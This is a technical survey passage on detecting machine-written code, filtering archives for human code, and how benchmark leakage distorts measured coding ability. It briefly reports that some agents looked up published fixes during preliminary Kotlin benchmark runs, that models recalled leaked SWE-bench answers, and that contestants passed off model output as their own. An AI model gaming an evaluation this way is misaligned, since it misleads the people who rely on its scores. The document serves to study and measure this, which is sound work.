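As with MOSS, similarity is less informative when a problem has few sensible solutions, because a model's rewrite would probably resemble the original whether a person or a model wrote it. The result also depends on which model does the rewriting, since its habits may differ from those of the model a contestant used.

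### Counting features of style

Stylistic detectors use features that a person could check by eye, such as variable names, blank lines, comments and the depth of nested loops. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, built one for a research competition on detecting machine-written code. It processes a program in these steps:

1. A small classifier guesses the programming language from short runs of characters.
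2. A parser for that language builds the syntax tree and finds the comments.
3. Another classifier labels each line as code or ordinary text.
4. The detector calculates the share of lines that are comments, and the share of words in those comments that are verbs.
5. If more than 30% of the lines look like ordinary text, it flags the program. Otherwise it mainly uses a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the calculated shares.

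The team started with about 30 features and kept only the two in step 4 for its main classifier. Most of the others, including several based on syntax trees, added little or led to overfitting.

A detector can learn quirks of its dataset instead of general differences between machine-written and human code. In about 5,000 of the 500,000 training samples, the name of the programming language stood alone on a line before the program, apparently left over from the formatting of a chatbot's answer. A rule that labeled these samples machine-written and all others human scored 0.05 higher than labeling everything human. But a Java program with the bare word "java" at the top won't compile, so this clue should almost never appear in an accepted contest submission. Comments are a better clue, but datasets such as TACO remove them.

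The same feature can suggest a model to one detector and a human to another. Yotkova and colleagues treat wordy comments as a sign of a model. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report that their trained detector labeled a GPT-4 function human-written, apparently because its detailed comments resembled a tutorial. The detector also labeled a person's two-line function machine-written, probably because the function was short and had no comments.

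### Training an encoder

An encoder is a model that turns a program into an embedding. To make a detector, researchers add a final layer that converts the embedding into a probability that the code is machine-written, then train the encoder and this layer on labelled examples. The trained detector splits a program into tokens, often keeping only the first 512, and flags the program if the probability is above a threshold, normally 0.5.

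The best-known examples differ mainly in their training data:

- GPTSniffer uses an encoder called CodeBERT, trained on Java code from people and ChatGPT. Suh and colleagues found that it did not generalise well to other languages, tasks and models.
- CoDet-M4, by Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025), in *CoDet-M4*, uses an encoder called UniXcoder. The researchers trained it on a collection of about 500,000 samples in Python, Java and C++, with machine-written code from five models, and removed all comments.
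- DroidDetect uses ModernBERT, in versions with 149 million and 396 million parameters. Its training data comes from a much larger collection called Droid.

Encoders outperform classifiers built on hand-made features when the test data resembles the training data. In the CoDet-M4 experiments, the encoder's F1 was 0.987, against 0.888 for the better of two classifiers that used measurements of the code. The encoder could learn small differences that nobody had thought to measure, possibly including some that exist only in the CoDet-M4 collection.

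### How well the Droid detectors generalise

For *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.06 million code samples in seven programming languages, with machine-written code from 43 models. The samples cover general code from GitHub, contest solutions, and research code, including data analysis. Much of the human contest code comes from TACO and CodeNet. The researchers did not exclude human code written after coding models became common, but they dropped the most uncertain human samples before training their final detectors.

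When DroidDetect had trained on all of this and only had to separate human from machine-written code, its F1 averaged about 0.99 across languages. The team also trained the smaller version on one type of code at a time. The table gives F1, multiplied by 100, when each version was tested on all three types:

| Training data | General code | Contest code | Research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 99.2 | 98.2 | 87.6 |
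| General code only | 99.3 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Contest code only | 49.6 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Research code only | 47.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |

A detector trained only on contest code was nearly perfect on contest code but close to useless on general code. Contest programs are short and complete, and they typically read input and print an answer. Web server code looks quite different, so features that distinguished human from machine-written code in contests may have no value there. Research code was difficult even for a detector trained on it.

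Switching to a new programming language lowered DroidDetect's scores less than switching to a new type of code. When trained only on Python, it scored between 80 and 89 on the other languages. Scores were higher when the test language was similar to the training languages. The version trained only on C and C++ scored 97 on Java and C#, but 67 on Go.

Orel and colleagues also ran existing detectors on Droid without retraining them. Fast-DetectGPT did best on average, scoring 75 on general code, 63 on contest code and 65 on research code. CoDet-M4 scored only 45 on contest code, although its training data included solutions from Codeforces and LeetCode. Training on the same type of code is therefore not enough for a detector to do well. Droid has code from many more models than CoDet-M4's training data, and its samples may contain comments, which that training data lacked.

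### AICD Bench

In February 2026, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, published a larger test with 2 million samples, 77 models and nine programming languages. For its main task, detectors trained on contest code in Python, Java and C++ and then had to classify a million other samples. The measure was macro-F1, which calculates F1 separately for human and machine-written code and averages the two. These are the averages over all detectors:

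| Type of code | Programming language | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Seen in training | 0.63 |
| Seen in training | New | 0.42 |
| New | Seen in training | 0.20 |
| New | New | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the whole test. None of the trained detectors reached that, and the best encoder scored 0.34. Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training, scored 0.45.

The averages make the field look somewhat worse than it is, because they appear to include detectors that failed completely. All six detectors that used syntax-tree features scored exactly 0.1802. Always choosing the more common class scored 0.4383, which implies that this class made up about 78% of the test. Always choosing the other class would score 0.18, so those six detectors probably did that. This does not explain the encoders' low scores.

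The detectors mostly erred by flagging human code as machine-written. They all flagged some of the same human programs, but there was no machine-written program that they all missed. The researchers found nothing obviously machine-like about the flagged human code and suggest that it was flagged because it differed from the human code in the training set. They also found that the encoders relied heavily on contest conventions, such as the `class Solution` line that LeetCode uses.

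Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, did better without any training for the task. It scored 0.62 on a 5% sample when Orel and colleagues had it reason step by step before answering. That is better than guessing but far too low for checking contestants' code.

AICD Bench also leaves out many of the models that people use. Its 11 model families include none from Anthropic, and the only OpenAI models are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The results therefore don't show how well any detector would recognise code from the models of late 2026.

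### The SemEval competition

Many of the same researchers organised SemEval-2026 Task 13, part of a yearly series of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) describes three subtasks. In subtask A, teams trained detectors on contest programs in three programming languages, then had to separate human-written code from machine-written code. In subtask B, they had to identify which family of models had written a program. Subtask C added code of mixed authorship and code made to look human.

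Some teams scored much higher on the unfamiliar test data in subtask A than the official CodeBERT baseline, which had a macro-F1 of 0.305. In *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) trained a language model to answer with a single token for "human" or "machine". They balanced the programming languages and stopped after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The model scored 0.789.

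The detector that Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) describe in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* came tenth of 81 with a score of 0.698, mostly because they raised the threshold for flagging a program as machine-written. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the same model scored 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, because it too often classified unfamiliar code as machine-written. They raised the threshold so that the detector flagged a program only when the model's probability was 1.0.

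*Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with CodeBERT. The model's F1 was 0.99 on familiar data and 0.35 on unfamiliar data, where it caught 88% of the machine-written code but only 22% of the programs it flagged were machine-written. Human programs must therefore have outnumbered machine-written ones by at least three to one in the unfamiliar data.

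That complicates the comparison with Chauhan and Nur, who report a higher score of 0.845 on test data, down from 0.993 on validation data. Their separate results for human and machine-written code imply that the test set had about equal numbers of each. If their detector kept the same error rates on a test with 22% machine-written code, its score would be about 0.76. The detector wrongly flagged 24% of human samples, and Chauhan and Nur say that a person must review its results before anyone acts on them.

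Yotkova and colleagues compared three pretrained encoders with their simpler stylistic detector. The encoders scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on validation data but only 0.25 to 0.49 on a test sample of 1,000 programs. One version of the stylistic detector was more stable but mediocre, scoring 0.65 on validation data and 0.64 on test data.

### Code with mixed authorship

Most detectors classify code as either human or machine, which is a poor fit for a program that a person started and a model finished. Droid includes such mixed-authorship programs, in which a model completed the last part, filled a gap in the middle, or rewrote the whole program. Adding them as a third class lowered DroidDetect's overall F1 from about 0.99 to between 0.94 and 0.95, even on familiar data.

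The drop was much larger on AICD Bench. The best detector there recognised only 39% of the mixed-authorship samples and labelled 58% of them fully machine-written. In SemEval's subtask C, Skurla and colleagues scored 0.686 overall. On unseen Droid samples, their detector had its lowest F1 of the four classes on mixed-authorship code, which it most often confused with machine-written code.

Some detector errors are disagreements about labels. Many of the difficult samples in AICD Bench came from a collection of human programs that a model had automatically rewritten. If the model replaced nearly every line, "machine-written" is a reasonable description of the text, even though a person devised the algorithm. A contest organizer may care more about who devised the algorithm, which a detector can't determine from the text alone.

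Code deliberately made to look human lowers detection further.

### From a flag to an accusation

Suppose a contest site receives 10,000 submissions, of which 2% are machine-written. It uses a detector with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01, which is better than most of the detectors above would do on unfamiliar code. The detector flags 180 of the 200 machine-written programs and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so about 65% of its 278 flags are correct.

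If the site punished every contestant whose program was flagged, about one in three punishments would be for code the contestant had written. That share depends heavily on the false positive rate. In the Droid tests, the larger DroidDetect wrongly flagged about 2% of human code. At that rate, with everything else the same, only 48% of the flags would be correct. With the error rates Chauhan and Nur measured, only 7% would be correct.

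A detector that wrongly flags one program by a contestant is likely to wrongly flag the next, because a contestant who writes short, tidy code without comments will probably do so in every program. A second flag therefore adds less evidence than it would if the detector's errors were independent, in which case two flags out of two would be correct more than 99% of the time. A steward needs evidence of another kind, such as a match with a planted solution or the contestant's explanation of how the program works.

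Estimating the share of machine-written submissions is easier than identifying each one, because it doesn't require knowing which flags are wrong. The detector flagged 2.78% of the submissions. If the site knows the detector's real error rates, it can recover the true share of 2% with the correction used for the GitHub estimates.

Measuring a false positive rate as low as 1% takes many human-written programs. A detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 10 out of 1,000, but it could easily flag 5 or 15 by chance.

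## How archives are cleaned: date cut-offs, records of origin and classifier filters

Training a detector and measuring its false positive rate both require code known to be written by people. Researchers try to extract such code from archives by keeping only code from before coding models existed, checking records of where a file came from, or running a classifier and dropping what it flags. Each method misses some machine-written code, discards some human code, or does both.

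### Choosing a cut-off date

A date cut-off is a rule that accepts code as human-written only if someone recorded it before a chosen date. Many researchers apply one by reusing an old dataset, and the dates they choose vary widely:

- Early 2021. Demirok and Kutlu (2024), in *AIGCodeSet*, took 4,755 Python programs from CodeNet. Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen (2025), in *MultiAIGCD*, took 32,148 programs in Java, Python and Go from the same source.
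- 2019. GPTSniffer's developers drew human functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of links to about 2 million GitHub files that GitHub and Microsoft Research released that year. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, still used it seven years later.
- 2018. Daniotti and colleagues took most of their human functions from this year.
- 2010. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, accepted only GitHub commits from 2008 to 2010, which gave them about 40,000 files.

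CodeNet came out a month before the Copilot preview, so it is about as recent as a safe source can be. Wang and colleagues end their window in 2010, which is much stricter than necessary. Coding models were not in public use until 2021, so the earlier cut-off excludes ten years of code for very little extra certainty. Go became public only in late 2009 and Rust in 2010, so the few files in those languages probably look little like current code.

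Patterson and colleagues chose CodeSearchNet, with its 2019 cut-off, because they had to be sure that it contained no AI code. They acknowledge that their dataset therefore lacks recent libraries. The old code was also hard to run. They set up three versions of Python, including the long-abandoned 2.7, but some repositories were missing and some libraries no longer installed. The original human file passed its project's tests in only 39% of the dataset's 10,488 records, though some failed only because the team found no matching tests.

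A date cut-off also limits the size of a dataset. Demirok and colleagues wanted up to 4,000 programs for each combination of language and verdict, but found only 1,755 Go programs that had crashed, and they could not add newer ones without giving up the cut-off.

Old human code can also make detection look easier than it is. Wang and colleagues paired their human-written files with the output of 11 recent models. A Python program from 2009 often contains `print x`, while a recent model writes `print(x)`, so a detector could separate many of the Python files by age alone. The topics also differ, with web and application development accounting for 56% of the machine-written files but 26% of the human ones.

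Models have probably also trained on much of this old public code. A probability-based detector may then wrongly flag a human program as machine-written, because code from the scoring model's training data can be highly predictable to that model.

### When a file's date misleads

A date cut-off works only if the date applies to the exact version of the file. GitHub has one date for the creation of a repository and another for each commit, and these can be years apart. If someone created a repository in 2014 and had an agent rewrite one of its files in 2025, a filter that uses the repository's creation date will accept the rewritten file as code from 2014. CodeSearchNet avoids this problem by recording the commit for each file, which identifies the exact version. Even a commit date isn't proof of age, because Git lets users set the date.

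A date cut-off can also wrongly reject human-written code that someone has re-uploaded. If a student copies a 2016 solution into a new repository in 2025, the only commit there is dated 2025.

A dataset's release date is a poor guide to the age of its files. TACO came out in December 2023 but includes APPS, from 2021. Excluding TACO would discard a lot of code that predates ChatGPT, but keeping the whole dataset could admit solutions written in the year after ChatGPT's release. Droid combines TACO with CodeNet and several other sources under a single "human" label, so selecting only the older code requires a date for each sample.

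Researchers can also misdate their sources. In a preprint of their study, Daniotti and colleagues date its HumanEval functions to 2022 and 2024. But HumanEval came out in July 2021, so the human examples may include older code than those dates suggest.

### Frozen snapshots

A frozen snapshot is an unchanging copy of an archive, so it can show that a file existed by a certain date without relying on the author's word. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, is the largest source of such evidence. It regularly crawls sites such as GitHub and GitLab, software distributions and package collections, and records when it found each item. *The Software Heritage Graph Dataset* (2019) describes more than 5 billion distinct source files from over 80 million projects.

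The archive identifies each file by a hash of its contents, and each directory by a hash that depends on everything inside it, a structure called a Merkle graph. Changing one character in a file changes its identifier and that of every directory containing it. A researcher can therefore check whether the archive held exactly the same text before June 2021.

Code that fails this check may still be old. Software Heritage crawls periodically, so a file from 2019 may not have entered the archive until 2022. A formatter that changes only the spacing also gives old code a new identifier. *The Software Heritage Graph Dataset* doesn't list contest sites among its sources, so contest submissions need a separate snapshot, such as CodeNet.

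A snapshot is useful for this purpose only if it is old enough. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) introduces The Stack v2, a training collection whose source code also came from Software Heritage. If a file first entered the archive in 2023, a chatbot could have written it.

### Tool signatures and contest sanctions

Some records show that a model probably helped write the code. A collector can drop every GitHub commit that names a coding agent, but this misses much machine-written code, as the trace counts showed.

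Wang and colleagues rejected signatures and watermarks for their study. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model puts in its output for software to detect. Both methods require the company that runs the model to cooperate, and neither covers existing unmarked code. A fragment is also hard to trace once someone has copied it to another site. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

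On Codeforces, a collector can drop "Skipped" submissions. This also removes honest resubmissions, and it leaves in uncaught cheating and permitted practice solutions.

### Why The Heap is not a collection of known human code

*The Heap* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of GitHub code in 57 programming languages and calls it contamination-free, meaning that models are unlikely to have trained on it. The code is therefore suitable for testing them.

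The team collected only code under copyleft licences, which require people who redistribute the software to share their changes on the same terms. Many model developers avoid such code. The team then compared each file with five existing collections, including The Stack, which Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) built from 3.1 terabytes of code under more permissive licences.

To find exact duplicates, they removed comments and spaces from each file and compared hashes. To find near duplicates, they cut each file into overlapping runs of seven characters and estimated the Jaccard similarity:

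J = number of distinct runs in both files / number of distinct runs in either file

J is the share of distinct runs that two files have in common, so it is 0.8 if they share 80 out of 100. The Heap's team marked a file as a near duplicate if J was above 0.7, but left the marked files in the collection so that users could decide which to remove. The Heap is therefore free of known overlap only after a user removes the marked files. The sample entry in the team's paper, a Lisp file, is an exact duplicate of a file in The Stack v2.

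None of these steps checks who wrote the code. The repositories date from January 2008 to August 2024, and the team downloaded the sample entry on 19 September 2024. ChatGPT had been out for almost two years by then, so people could have added machine-written code even to the old repositories.

Orel and colleagues added 50,000 samples from The Heap to AICD Bench as human-written code, on the grounds that The Heap does not overlap with The Stack. The Droid study also used The Heap, removing the marked duplicates and testing its detectors on 15,000 samples per programming language as human code. The larger DroidDetect classified 96.3% of these samples as human. The other 3.7% count as errors, although some of them may not be human-written.

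Removing duplicates may even make authorship less certain, because it discards the files whose age is easiest to establish. The Stack came out in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, so any code in The Heap that exactly matches a file in The Stack existed by then. Someone looking for human code would do better to keep these duplicates and drop the rest, although Copilot could have written a few. But models have probably trained on the duplicates, so they don't suit someone who needs code that models haven't seen.

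### Droid's uncertainty filter

Droid's human samples include some recent code that may be machine-written. Orel and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a classifier:

1. They trained a detector on the data with its original labels.
2. They measured how uncertain the detector was about each sample labelled human.
3. They removed the most uncertain 7% from the training data.
4. They trained the detector again on what remained.

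They measured the detector's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each step of training, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the network on the same program several times. Each run uses a slightly different network, and the more the answers vary, the less certain the detector is.

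These invented results show five runs on each of three programs labelled human. The numbers are the probabilities that the program is machine-written:

| Program | Five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35, 0.62, 0.48, 0.71, 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A filter based on this variation would remove program A, which might be machine-written or just unusual. It would keep program B even if a model wrote it, because the detector confidently classifies it as human-written. It would also keep program C, which the detector rates as most likely to be mislabelled. A filter based on confidence in the label "human" would remove C but still keep B.

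Program B may be a common case, because the detector trained on the same wrong labels that the filter is supposed to find. Orel and colleagues rely on the fact that neural networks tend to learn the general patterns in correctly labelled data before they memorise the exceptions. This helps if wrong labels are rare and scattered. If thousands of contestants submitted similar machine-written solutions that are all labelled human, the detector can learn that this style is human.

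Removing a fixed 7% of the samples labelled human also limits how accurate the filter can be. If 10% of those samples were machine-written, even a perfect ranking would leave 3 machine-written samples in every 93 kept. If only 2% were machine-written, at least five of every seven samples removed would be human code.

The filter improved the detectors' scores slightly. The table gives F1, multiplied by 100, for the smaller (base) and larger versions of DroidDetect:

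| Classes | Base, unfiltered | Base, filtered | Large, unfiltered | Large, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine | 99.15 | 99.18 | 99.22 | 99.25 |
| The same, plus mixed authorship | 93.86 | 94.36 | 94.43 | 95.17 |
| The same, plus code made to look human | 92.52 | 92.95 | 93.14 | 94.30 |

These gains don't show that the filter removed machine-written code, because removing difficult human samples would also make the classes easier to separate in training. If mislabelled code had been the main problem, we might expect the clearest gain when the detector only has to distinguish human from machine. That gain was 0.03 points, which could easily be chance, although scores above 99 leave little room for improvement. Gains were larger with the additional classes, which are harder to tell apart from human code.

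The paper is also inconsistent about which set the team filtered. It says that they measured uncertainty on the human part of the test set but removed the uncertain samples from the training set. One of these is probably a mistake. The difference matters because removing difficult samples from the test set would raise the scores even if the detector had not improved.

A better check would be to compare how much old and recent code the filter removes. Droid includes programs from CodeNet, which are almost certainly human-written because of their age. If the filter mainly finds machine-written code, it should remove very few of these and a much larger share of recent contest solutions. If it removes similar shares of both, it is mostly finding code that is hard to classify. The samples would need to be matched by language and type of code, which also affect uncertainty. Orel and colleagues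 marked the suspicious samples in the published dataset, so other researchers could run this comparison, or keep the samples if they distrust the filter.

### How much a classifier leaves behind

An ordinary classifier filter removes every program that a detector flags. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 programs, 30% of them machine-written, and the detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.80 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05. The filter removes 2,400 of the 3,000 machine-written programs and 350 of the 7,000 human ones. Of the 7,250 programs left, 600 (8.3%) are machine-written.

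For a starting prevalence p, the share of machine-written code that remains is

r = p(1 − TPR) / [p(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)]

The result depends heavily on the starting prevalence and the true positive rate. With the false positive rate still at 0.05, the remaining shares are:

| Starting prevalence | TPR 0.50 | TPR 0.80 | TPR 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
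| 60% | 44.1% | 24.0% | 7.3% |

The detector would need a true positive rate of about 98% to reduce the machine-written share of an archive from 30% to below 1%. Some detectors reach that rate on data like their training set, but the tests on unfamiliar code give little reason to expect it in a new archive.

Running the same detector again would not help, since it would give the remaining programs the same scores. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the 8.3% to 1.9%. But two detectors will often miss the same machine-written programs, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

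The classifier's errors are also systematic. It discards the 350 human programs that look most like a model's work and keeps the 600 machine-written programs that look most human. A researcher studying how people write code will therefore get a biased sample, even if machine-written programs make up only a small share of what remains.

### Combining the filters

| Filter | Machine-written code it misses | Human code it discards |
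|---|---|---|
| Date cut-off before June 2021 | Very little, if the dates are right | Everything newer |
| Snapshot from before June 2021 | Very little | Everything newer, and old code that nobody archived |
| Tool signatures | Anything without a mark | Code with a mistaken match |
| Contest sanctions | Uncaught cheating and permitted use | Honest resubmissions |
| Classifier | Code that looks human | Code that looks machine-written |

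A date cut-off or an old snapshot is the best choice for anyone who can work with old code. Filtering newer collections by signatures and sanctions takes little effort and removes some machine-written code, but most of what remains has no evidence of authorship. A classifier can reduce the machine-written share further, though it makes the errors described above.

It makes sense to use a classifier only on code that has no good evidence of age. Suppose a collection has 5,000 human-written programs from a 2020 snapshot and 5,000 recent programs, 30% of which are machine-written. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of human programs and misses 20% of machine-written ones, running it on everything would discard 250 programs from the snapshot for no benefit. Running it only on the recent programs would keep those 250, and 300 machine-written programs would remain in either case.

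Those 300 make up 3.5% of the cleaned collection but 8.3% of its recent part. If the published dataset leaves out the dates, users can't separate the recent part from the older one. A researcher who selects problems from 2025, or programs that use a new library, draws only from the recent part, which is less reliable.

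## What contamination does to measured coding ability

Researchers usually report a model's coding ability as the share of problems it solves or its standing among human competitors. Leaked answers can raise that share, because the model may recall a solution instead of working it out. Machine-written contest submissions distort the model's standing, because some supposedly human results come from other models.

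### Which leaks raise a score

A model's training data can contain a benchmark's problems, its answers or both. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested four combinations:

- Inputs only: the training data contains the problems but not the answers.
- Outputs only: it contains the answers but not the problems.
- Unpaired: it contains both, but in separate places.
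- Paired: it contains each problem together with its answer.

The tasks were writing code from a description, translating code into another programming language, and summarising code in words. The team trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch so that they could deliberately add test material to the training data. They then fine-tuned both models, training them further on examples of the task. With up to 100,000 examples and 50 passes through them, none of the four leaks significantly raised either model's scores.

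Paired leaks did raise GPT-2's scores when the team skipped the fine-tuning. It scored 34.8 for translating Java into C# with the leak and 21.0 without it, on a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference answer. When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on only 500 examples, the advantage generally lasted for about five passes through them and then faded, so enough later training can hide a leak, at least in a model this small.

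Retraining the two larger models, LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion), was impractical, so the team took 100 samples for each test from the models' published training data. When a setting required the missing half of a sample, they wrote it themselves. For comparison, they copied each sample and changed its function and variable names. Only paired leaks raised the scores, by a relative 6–22% for writing code and 7–18% for summaries. Some of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. The 22%, for example, is StarCoder's rise from 4.7 to 5.8 out of 100 on Python.

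By contrast, CodeLlama's pass@1 on HumanEval more than doubled after it was trained directly on reworded answers, but the samples here made up only a tiny part of LLaMA's and StarCoder's training data. The two experiments also used different measures, and a program can closely resemble the reference answer but still fail its tests.

The comparison with renamed copies also has a weakness. When LLaMA translated Python into Java after an unpaired leak, it scored 24.8 on the original samples and 26.5 on the renamed ones, with almost no variation between runs. The study reports a p-value of 1.000 for this difference, which makes sense only if the statistical test was only for gains. "No significant difference" should therefore read "no significant gain". The result also suggests that renaming alone can shift a score by about 7%, which is more than the smallest gain the study attributes to paired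 leaks.

The larger models were also not tested with both paired and unpaired leaks on the same task. The clearest evidence that pairing matters comes from code-writing tasks, where a leaked answer helped only if its description had leaked with it. A bare contest submission contains no problem statement, but datasets such as CodeContests and TACO, along with many evaluation logs, include the statement with the solutions. This makes them more harmful than archives of bare submissions.

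Yang and colleagues conclude that developers needn't remove unpaired or partial material before training. Results from two older models are not enough to support that conclusion. StarCoderBase did better on MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data. The search for matches looked only for solutions, so some of the matching files may also have contained the problems.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

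SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers checked for fairness. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became a standard test of coding agents. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

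OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description left out. For instance, the tests for one task from the Python tool Pylint pass only if the fix defines a function named `get_annotation`, though a correct fix could use any name. In another 26 tasks, the tests also checked features that the description never mentioned.

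Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, but a leak can also help a model pass a faulty test. A model that has memorized the original fix can use the exact function name the tests require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of these, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. The model's reasoning included a note that Django had added this parameter "maybe" around version 4.1 or 4.2.

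OpenAI looked for leaks directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes from memory. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the description and the exact fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check whether it had done so in the strongest cases.

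The leaks are well established, but it is unclear how much they affected scores. OpenAI does not report how many tasks the models recalled. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks only because of leaks, those solutions added 6.2 percentage points to its score. This figure leaves out any help from leaks on sound tasks, though the model might have solved those anyway.

Leakage doesn't explain why progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, leaving little room for improvement.

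OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder leaks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes Pro as more difficult, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. If a model scores lower on Pro than on Verified, the added difficulty could explain the whole gap.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

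A score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a benchmark with that many broken tasks. The model passed about 587 tasks, but OpenAI's agent-assisted review flagged all but 531 as broken, so at least 56 of the passes were on flagged tasks. Tests that were too weak could explain about 30 of these, since incomplete fixes can pass them. That leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or a misleading description. The model may have used the surrounding code to guess what the tests required, or it may have remembered the solutions.

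### Private code at JetBrains

Testing a model on code that was never public should reduce leakage. In July, JetBrains (2026), which created the Kotlin programming language, published a benchmark with 105 tasks from public projects. In preliminary runs for a second version, some agents looked up the published fixes. *The Kotlin Benchmark* describes the new version, which has 70 public tasks and 30 from JetBrains' private code. Agents have no network access on the public tasks. Each of 13 agents attempted every task three times, with a limit of 30 minutes.

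Antipov (2026), in *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?*, a news report on the results, gives separate public and private scores for two of the agents, and private scores for two more. The missing public scores follow from the overall results that JetBrains (2026) published on 20 November:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 86.2% | 44.4% | 42 |
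| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 84.8% | 53.3% | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about 71% | 58.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | about 64% | 60.0% | 4 |

Fable's score was 42 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, while Gemini's was 4 points lower. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain this gap, because we would expect harder tasks to lower every model's score by a broadly similar amount. Training on the public projects could explain it if some models had learned more from them than others. JetBrains considers this possible and plans to check whether models reproduced memorised fixes.

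But the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. All the private tasks concern backend code, which runs on servers, but only 20 of the 70 public ones do. Fable may be relatively weak at backend Kotlin. The agents also kept their network access on the private tasks, and some may have made better use of it. Comparing the private tasks with only the public backend ones would remove the first difference.

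With only 30 private tasks, chance also affects the scores. If an agent tends to succeed or fail on all three attempts at a task, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. The order of the top few agents on private code is therefore weak evidence of which is better, but the difference between Fable's gap and Gemini's is harder to attribute to chance.

Even if training explains that difference, the cause could be familiarity with the project rather than leaked answers. A model trained repeatedly on a public project learns how its parts fit together and what its maintainers prefer, which helps it fix bugs even when the fixes weren't in its training data. That advantage is real, but it won't carry over to a company's private code.

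Another private test gave a different ranking. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results for eight agents on ten tasks from companies' private codebases. Fable 5.1 came first, with 38.8%. Because the test had no matching public tasks, that low score could be due entirely to the tasks' difficulty.

### How a model gets a contest rating

Comparing a model with people requires a human yardstick, and Pan and colleagues call the Codeforces rating the de facto gold standard. On Codeforces, a contestant becomes an Expert at 1600, a Grandmaster at 2400 and a Legendary Grandmaster at 3000. The site adapts the Elo system from chess, in which the expected score of player A against player B is

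E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where Ra and Rb are their ratings. A player rated 1800 should beat one rated 1600 about 76% of the time. After a game, the system adjusts each rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how quickly ratings change. One can apply this to a contest by treating the final ranking as a set of one-on-one games in which each entrant beats everyone ranked below them.

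A model's rating can be worked out from the same formula. Researchers run the model on a contest's problems and count how many people finished ahead of it. They then find the rating R at which the formula predicts that number:

people ahead = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((R − Rᵢ)/400))

The sum runs over all human entrants, and Rᵢ is the rating of entrant i. Averaging over many contests makes the result steadier. To get a percentile, researchers can take the share of entrants who finished behind the model or compare its rating with those of all the site's users.

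### When the human entrants use models

Suppose two contestants are both rated 1600, and one starts using a model that performs at 2400. Their equal ratings imply that each should win half the time, but the honest contestant now wins only about 1% of the time. With a K-factor of 20, the honest contestant at first loses about 10 points per contest to the AI user.

These changes also affect the ratings of models that researchers compare with the contestants. In a hypothetical contest, 1,000 people all have the same skill and a rating of 1500. A model beats each of them 90% of the time, so 100 people finish ahead of it and its rating is 1882.

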